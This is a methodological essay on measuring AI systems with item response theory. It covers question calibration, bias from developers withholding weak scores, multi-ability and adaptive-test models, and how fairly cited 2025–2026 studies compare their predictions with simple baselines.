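Mislevy and colleagues explain that testing programmes keep adding questions so that old ones don't become easier as examinees share them. Each examinee answers some questions with known properties, which count towards the score, and a few new ones, which don't. The programme estimates examinees' abilities from the known questions and uses those estimates to calibrate the new ones, which can then count in later tests. Evaluators of AI systems could do the same with private questions, but they would need old questions that have not leaked and enough unrelated systems to calibrate each new batch.

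### Results that nobody publishes

In Kang's simulations, weaker systems took easier tests. The item response model could correct for this because whether a result was missing did not depend on whether the system had been lucky. That condition fails when developers withhold disappointing scores. As the earlier example showed, a developer can inflate its own system's estimated ability this way. Selective reporting can also distort the estimates for systems whose developers published everything.

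Suppose many systems with an ability of 1 take a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. They should average 50%, with chance variation of about 10 points. If developers publish only scores above 50%, the published scores will average about 58%. If other benchmarks have already established the systems' abilities, the model will estimate this benchmark's difficulty at about 0.68 instead of 1. When an honest developer reports a score of 50%, the benchmark will then give that system an ability estimate of 0.68. Publishing more scores selected in the same way would make the wrong difficulty estimate look more certain.

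The public data available on an AI system depends on its developer's disclosure habits. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected systems. Estimates of the computing power used in training were available for all 35 open-weight systems but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. Results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, existed for 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven systems had both. Costa argues that anyone who treats such gaps as random is making a statistical assumption about what is actually a pattern of disclosure.

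Many results can also share one source. Costa counted 71 substantial quantitative findings, and 52 came from one METR programme. The programme used related tasks and methods for these findings, so an error in it could affect all 52. They are useful measurements of many systems, but they don't independently confirm one another.

An evaluator can model the reporting process, for example by assuming that low scores are less likely to be reported. But the evaluator can seldom estimate how strong this effect is from the available scores, because that would require the missing ones. Independent organisations can avoid the problem by deciding which systems and benchmarks to run before seeing any results.

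Evaluators would have to run many systems on the same tests to estimate how the tests' scales relate. Costa compared two versions of METR's measure using seven systems, and MMLU with its harder successor using six. With so few systems, the comparisons could reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more in how one scale relates to the other. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 systems run on both tests, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Costa recommends choosing them from different families and from the whole range of earlier scores.

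## Do models with several abilities predict new results better than averages?

If separate abilities are real, estimates of them should be better than an average at predicting results that weren't used to fit the model. Researchers have tested this with AI systems, but their tests differ in which results they hold out and in how strong the competing methods are.

### What a fair test requires

| What the researchers hold out | What a good prediction shows | Simple rival |
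|---|---|---|
| Questions from a benchmark the system has attempted | A shorter test can replace the full one | The system's average on that benchmark |
| A benchmark that only other systems have attempted | Results carry over from one task to another | Regression on the system's other results |
| A benchmark that no system has attempted | The descriptions of its questions are informative | The system's average for each kind of question |
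| Newer, stronger systems | The items' properties still hold | The average on a random sample of questions |

The baselines should use the same information as the model. If the model uses each question's topic, for example, its predictions should be compared with averages for each topic as well as with one overall average.

Researchers often report the mean absolute error for scores on whole tasks. If the predictions are 60% and 80% and the actual scores are 55% and 89%, the errors are 5 and 9 percentage points, with a mean of 7. For single questions, they often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so a method that gives every question the same chance has an AUC of 0.5.

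The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model that gives every pass a 51% chance and every failure a 50% chance has a perfect AUC of 1, although its probabilities barely differ between passes and failures. Such a model would have a poor Brier score. Measurement layouts beat the average on the Brier score for most of the simulated agents.

It also matters whether the AUC measures how well a model ranks systems on one question or how well it ranks questions for one system, because a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Knowing which systems are strong helps with the first, and knowing which questions are hard helps with the second.

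### Why an unseen task is harder than an unseen question

If a system has passed 60 of 100 algebra questions, its average is a good prediction of its score on more algebra questions from the same source. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, and with 1,000 questions it falls to 1.5.

Predicting a system's score in a different subject is harder. Xie and colleagues found that the median correlation between language models' scores in pairs of subjects was 0.916 across 56 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, but the lowest was 0.489. If scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 15 points, predicting a system's score in one subject from its score in another leaves a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.916²) ≈ 6 points at the median correlation and 13 points at the lowest. More questions in the subject already tested would hardly reduce the error, but questions from other subjects might.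 A model with several abilities should have its main advantage over averages here, because it can use each result to predict scores on tasks that need the same abilities.

Some studies of shortened benchmarks make the problem easier by predicting the score on all the questions, including those the system has already answered. If a system has answered half the questions, a prediction that is 10 points wrong on the other half is only 5 points wrong overall.

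### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted their statistical model to 55 of the language models. For the other 10, they used answers to a few questions from 16 tasks to predict scores on 112 other tasks.

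Their formula includes a general ability that affects every question, and two further abilities whose weights vary:

P = σ(α(θ_g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − δ))

Here α is the question's discrimination and δ its difficulty. The fitting objective also favors accurate predictions from the general ability alone, which keeps the estimates stable when there are few results.

After 16 questions, the mean absolute error was below 7 points, and after 128 it was below 6. Some of this error is unavoidable, because each actual score came from only 128 questions. If a system's true success rate on a task is 50%, chance alone moves its score by 3.5 points on average.

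The 112 tasks were new to the test systems, but the other 55 language models had attempted all of them, so the researchers already had estimates of how hard each question was and which abilities it required. The study therefore shows that a short test can replace many established ones, but not that it can predict results on a benchmark that no model has attempted. The random splits also put closely related models in both groups, since 17 of the 65 language models belonged to the Qwen family. The main analysis left out reasoning models, but in a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning did not make the predictions noticeably less accurate.

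### Several abilities or better questions?

Krumdick and colleagues used an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. Adaptive tests of a single ability usually choose the question that provides the most information about it, calculated as α²P(1 − P). With α = 1, a question that the system has a 50% chance of passing provides 0.25 units of information, while one it has a 90% chance of passing provides 0.09.

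With several abilities, the best question also depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. Suppose the estimates of two abilities each have a variance of 1, and an error in the first matters nine times as much for the target tasks. One question would reduce the first variance to 0.8, and another would reduce the second to 0.5. The first question is better because its benefit is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, compared with 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the other. The researchers choose questions this way.

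Questions also differ in length, counting both the question and the answer. With GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as one about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose questions by expected benefit divided by expected number of tokens, the total needed to reach an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Randomly chosen questions needed almost 400,000. Choosing the questions with the fewest tokens, regardless of their benefit, gave much worse predictions.

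These savings come mostly from the choice of questions. After 16 questions, an adaptive test with a one-ability model predicted the unseen tasks about as well as the three-ability model did. After 128 questions, the three-ability model had a lower error on every task and for almost every system. Even after 16, it was much better for Qwen2-Math-7B, the hardest system to predict. Qwen2-Math-7B is a mathematics specialist, the kind of system for which a single ability should work worst.

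The extra abilities barely improved predictions for new questions from a task the system had already attempted. The table gives each method's mean absolute error in percentage points, using the best way of choosing questions for that method.

| Method | After 16 questions | After 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task average, adjusted towards other systems' scores | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Regression | 6.3 | 3.7 |
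| One ability, equal discriminations | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| One ability, varying discriminations | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Three abilities | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The adjusted average was a weak baseline on unseen tasks. With no results from the task, it predicts the other systems' average score and ignores how strong the new system is. An evaluator could easily improve it by adding the new system's lead on the observed tasks. If other systems average 60% on the observed tasks and 40% on the unseen one, and the new system scores 70% on the observed tasks, the prediction would be 50%. The one-ability model makes a similar adjustment, so it is the fairer baseline.

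Regression, a stronger baseline, used the 55 language models to learn a separate formula for each task. Once it had 1,024 questions chosen in advance, it predicted results better than the three-ability model. An evaluator who can ask that many questions and knows which tasks matter may not need a model of abilities.

### Can 41 systems support 35 abilities?

Three abilities are too few for a developer to know what to improve. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for each of 41 language models in *Beyond Scores*. Twenty-two of the abilities are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials and probability, and 13 are thinking skills, such as breaking a problem into parts. A language model filled in the Q-matrix, and experts checked a tenth of its labels. The researchers then fitted a neural network, constrained so that more of an ability never lowers the predicted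 chance of success.

In one test, they estimated the abilities from 90% of a benchmark's questions and predicted the results on the rest. In another, they used results on one benchmark to predict results on another.

| Method | AUC on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| 35 abilities, same benchmark | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| 35 abilities, different benchmark | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| System's overall average | 0.50 |
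| One-ability item response model | 0.50 |
| Random guesses | 0.47 to 0.50 |

The average and the one-ability model could only have scored 0.5, so the gap looks more impressive than it is. Zhang and colleagues gave all unseen questions the same difficulty and discrimination, and calculated the AUC separately for each system. Both methods therefore predicted that a given system had the same chance of success on every unseen question. The 35-ability model's predictions could differ between questions because it also used their labels in the Q-matrix.

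A fairer comparison would use averages for each label. Suppose a system passes 90% of arithmetic questions and 50% of calculus questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. Predicting 90% for the arithmetic questions and 50% for the calculus questions gives an AUC of 0.74. If calculus is harder for every system, the other systems' averages for each label would predict just as well without an ability profile. The results therefore show that the labels are informative, but they don't show that the 35 estimated abilities add anything to a table of averages by label.

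Whether 41 systems are enough depends on what the researchers want to estimate. If the labels and difficulties are right, the reliability of an estimate of a system's algebra ability depends mainly on how many algebra questions the system has answered. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks, and the estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten.

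Showing that the abilities are distinct requires more than 41 systems. The 35 abilities form 595 pairs, and with 41 systems a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16. For chemistry, the method uses 58 abilities, but 41 systems can differ from one another in at most 40 independent ways. The neural network is also large for the data. It has about 393,000 connections between its hidden layers, while 41 systems produce only 20,500 results on the 500-question benchmark MATH500.

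Zhang and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.66 between estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks as evidence that the abilities are stable. One general mathematical ability could also produce that result. The evidence would be more convincing if algebra estimates from one benchmark correlated more strongly with algebra estimates from another than with geometry estimates from that other benchmark.

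### Unfamiliar questions and stronger systems

Shang, Tang and He (2026) used embeddings instead of a Q-matrix in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. Their model estimates each question's demands from its embedding and combines them with several abilities for each system. They tested it on 11 groups of questions, such as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia.

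On new questions from a familiar group, the model ranked systems better than their averages did, and better than a one-ability model that also used embeddings. The comparison was mixed with lasso regression, which predicts each system's results directly from the most useful numbers in the embeddings, without any shared abilities.

The model performed much worse on unfamiliar groups. When it ranked questions for a single system, its AUC was often close to 0.5. Shang and colleagues summarised each set of AUCs by its 90th percentile, so about 90% of systems had AUCs no higher than the reported value. The model could still sometimes rank systems on unfamiliar questions, probably because strong systems tend to do well on all kinds of questions.

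*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes an experiment in which prediction methods were fitted to data from weaker language models and then used to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. A simple average over a random tenth of the questions beat nearly every more elaborate method, including one based on item response theory. The only method that did better uses a random sample to correct its predictions, and its advantage was within the margin of error.

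The elaborate methods rely on patterns among weaker systems that may not hold for stronger ones. The average score on a random sample of questions doesn't depend on those patterns, so it is unbiased for any system, though imprecise when the sample is small. Evaluators measuring a new record-breaking system can't be sure the patterns hold, so they should include some randomly chosen questions as a check.

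Simple methods also work well when there are few systems to learn from. *Learning More from Less* (2026) predicts a new system's results using only the share of earlier systems that passed each question. This method recovered rankings more reliably than regression on every earlier system's individual answers, which requires estimating more values from the same few results.

### Ranking needs fewer abilities

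An evaluator who wants only a ranking can tolerate large errors in predicted scores if the errors affect all systems equally. In Kang's simulations, a one-ability model ranked systems well even when they had taken different tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested ranking with real results. It estimated item properties from 102 language models, then assessed versions of six others saved at different points in training.

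They ranked these versions on one benchmark and compared the ranking with scores on another that was supposed to measure the same ability. The table shows how many places apart the two ranks were on average.

| Questions used | Average, random questions | Ability estimate, random questions | Ability estimate, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
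| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 10 questions, replacing the average with an ability estimate brought the ranks 5.9 places closer, and choosing questions adaptively brought them another 4.0 places closer. With 500 questions, the two changes together brought the ranks less than one place closer.

Choosing questions adaptively made a larger difference to the stability of the scores. With 100 questions, it cut the fluctuations between successive versions of a language model by about two thirds, while the ability estimate alone cut them by a tenth. It also avoided mislabelled questions (those with wrong answer keys), which tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

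All these gains came from models with one ability per benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues also tried multidimensional models, which gave worse results. They warn that item properties need regular updates, because every question that none of the original systems could answer receives the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would quickly give a stronger system those questions but could not rank them by difficulty.

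### Do skill profiles explain failures?

Developers may want to know why a system fails. The subtraction network explained students' failures with a list of the skills they had or lacked. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) applied the same kind of model to AI, including the rule that success on a question requires every skill the question tests. The data covered 2,765 language models and 903 hard mathematics questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

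With 28 skills, there are about 268 million possible profiles, too many to list, so the algorithm updates one skill of one language model at a time, much like a Gibbs sampler. It also revises a draft of the Q-matrix. The draft is made by sorting the questions into 28 groups, one for each skill, using embeddings of the questions and their solutions. Each entry in the draft has a 90% prior probability of being right, and the algorithm can change it based on the language models' results.

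One question asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. The draft matrix listed only the range of functions as a skill for this question, and the revised matrix added equation solving, which the solution does require. In another question, complex numbers appear in the solution but aren't needed to reach the answer. The revised matrix replaced that skill with equation solving and the range of functions. These corrections are plausible, and experts would struggle to find them by hand across hundreds of questions.

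Simulations with 30 skills show how much data the method needs. In the table, systems with all the skills a question required passed it 70% of the time, and the others passed it 30% of the time.

| Systems | Questions | Questions with every required skill identified correctly | Systems with a completely correct profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 86% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 61% |
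| 3,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 94% |

Testing more systems improves the estimated Q-matrix, but identifying a system's complete skill profile takes more questions. The real data resemble the middle row, where about 98% of individual skills were classified correctly. But the simulated results followed the model's rule exactly, and real results may not. In the real data, systems that supposedly had every required skill still failed about half the time. A yes-or-no skill such as "solve equations" may be too broad to cover questions of very different difficulty.

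For ranking systems, the profiles add little to the average, since a system's average skill probability had a correlation of 0.96 with its percentage of correct answers. The profiles do show differences between skills that an overall average hides. For example, DeepSeek models had an average probability of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations. Averages for each group of questions might have shown the same difference, but Liu and colleagues did not compare the profiles with them. Their main analysis also did not test predictions on held-out questions.

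An unrepresentative sample can also distort the profiles. Llama 2 models appeared to have more skills than the newer Llama 3 models and had a higher average score. The researchers had removed every language model that answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, so the remaining Llama 2 models may have been unusually strong.

Good predictions would not confirm an explanation. In the object-permanence study, one simulated agent's results were almost perfectly predictable, although its profile was wrong. A more direct test is to give a system the output of the skill it supposedly lacks, as Wang and colleagues did when they gave vision-language models descriptions of the pictures. If a profile attributes DeepSeek's failures to vector operations, evaluators could provide the result of the vector step and see whether the system solves the problem. In some trials, they would also need to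 provide a different intermediate result, because any hint might help.
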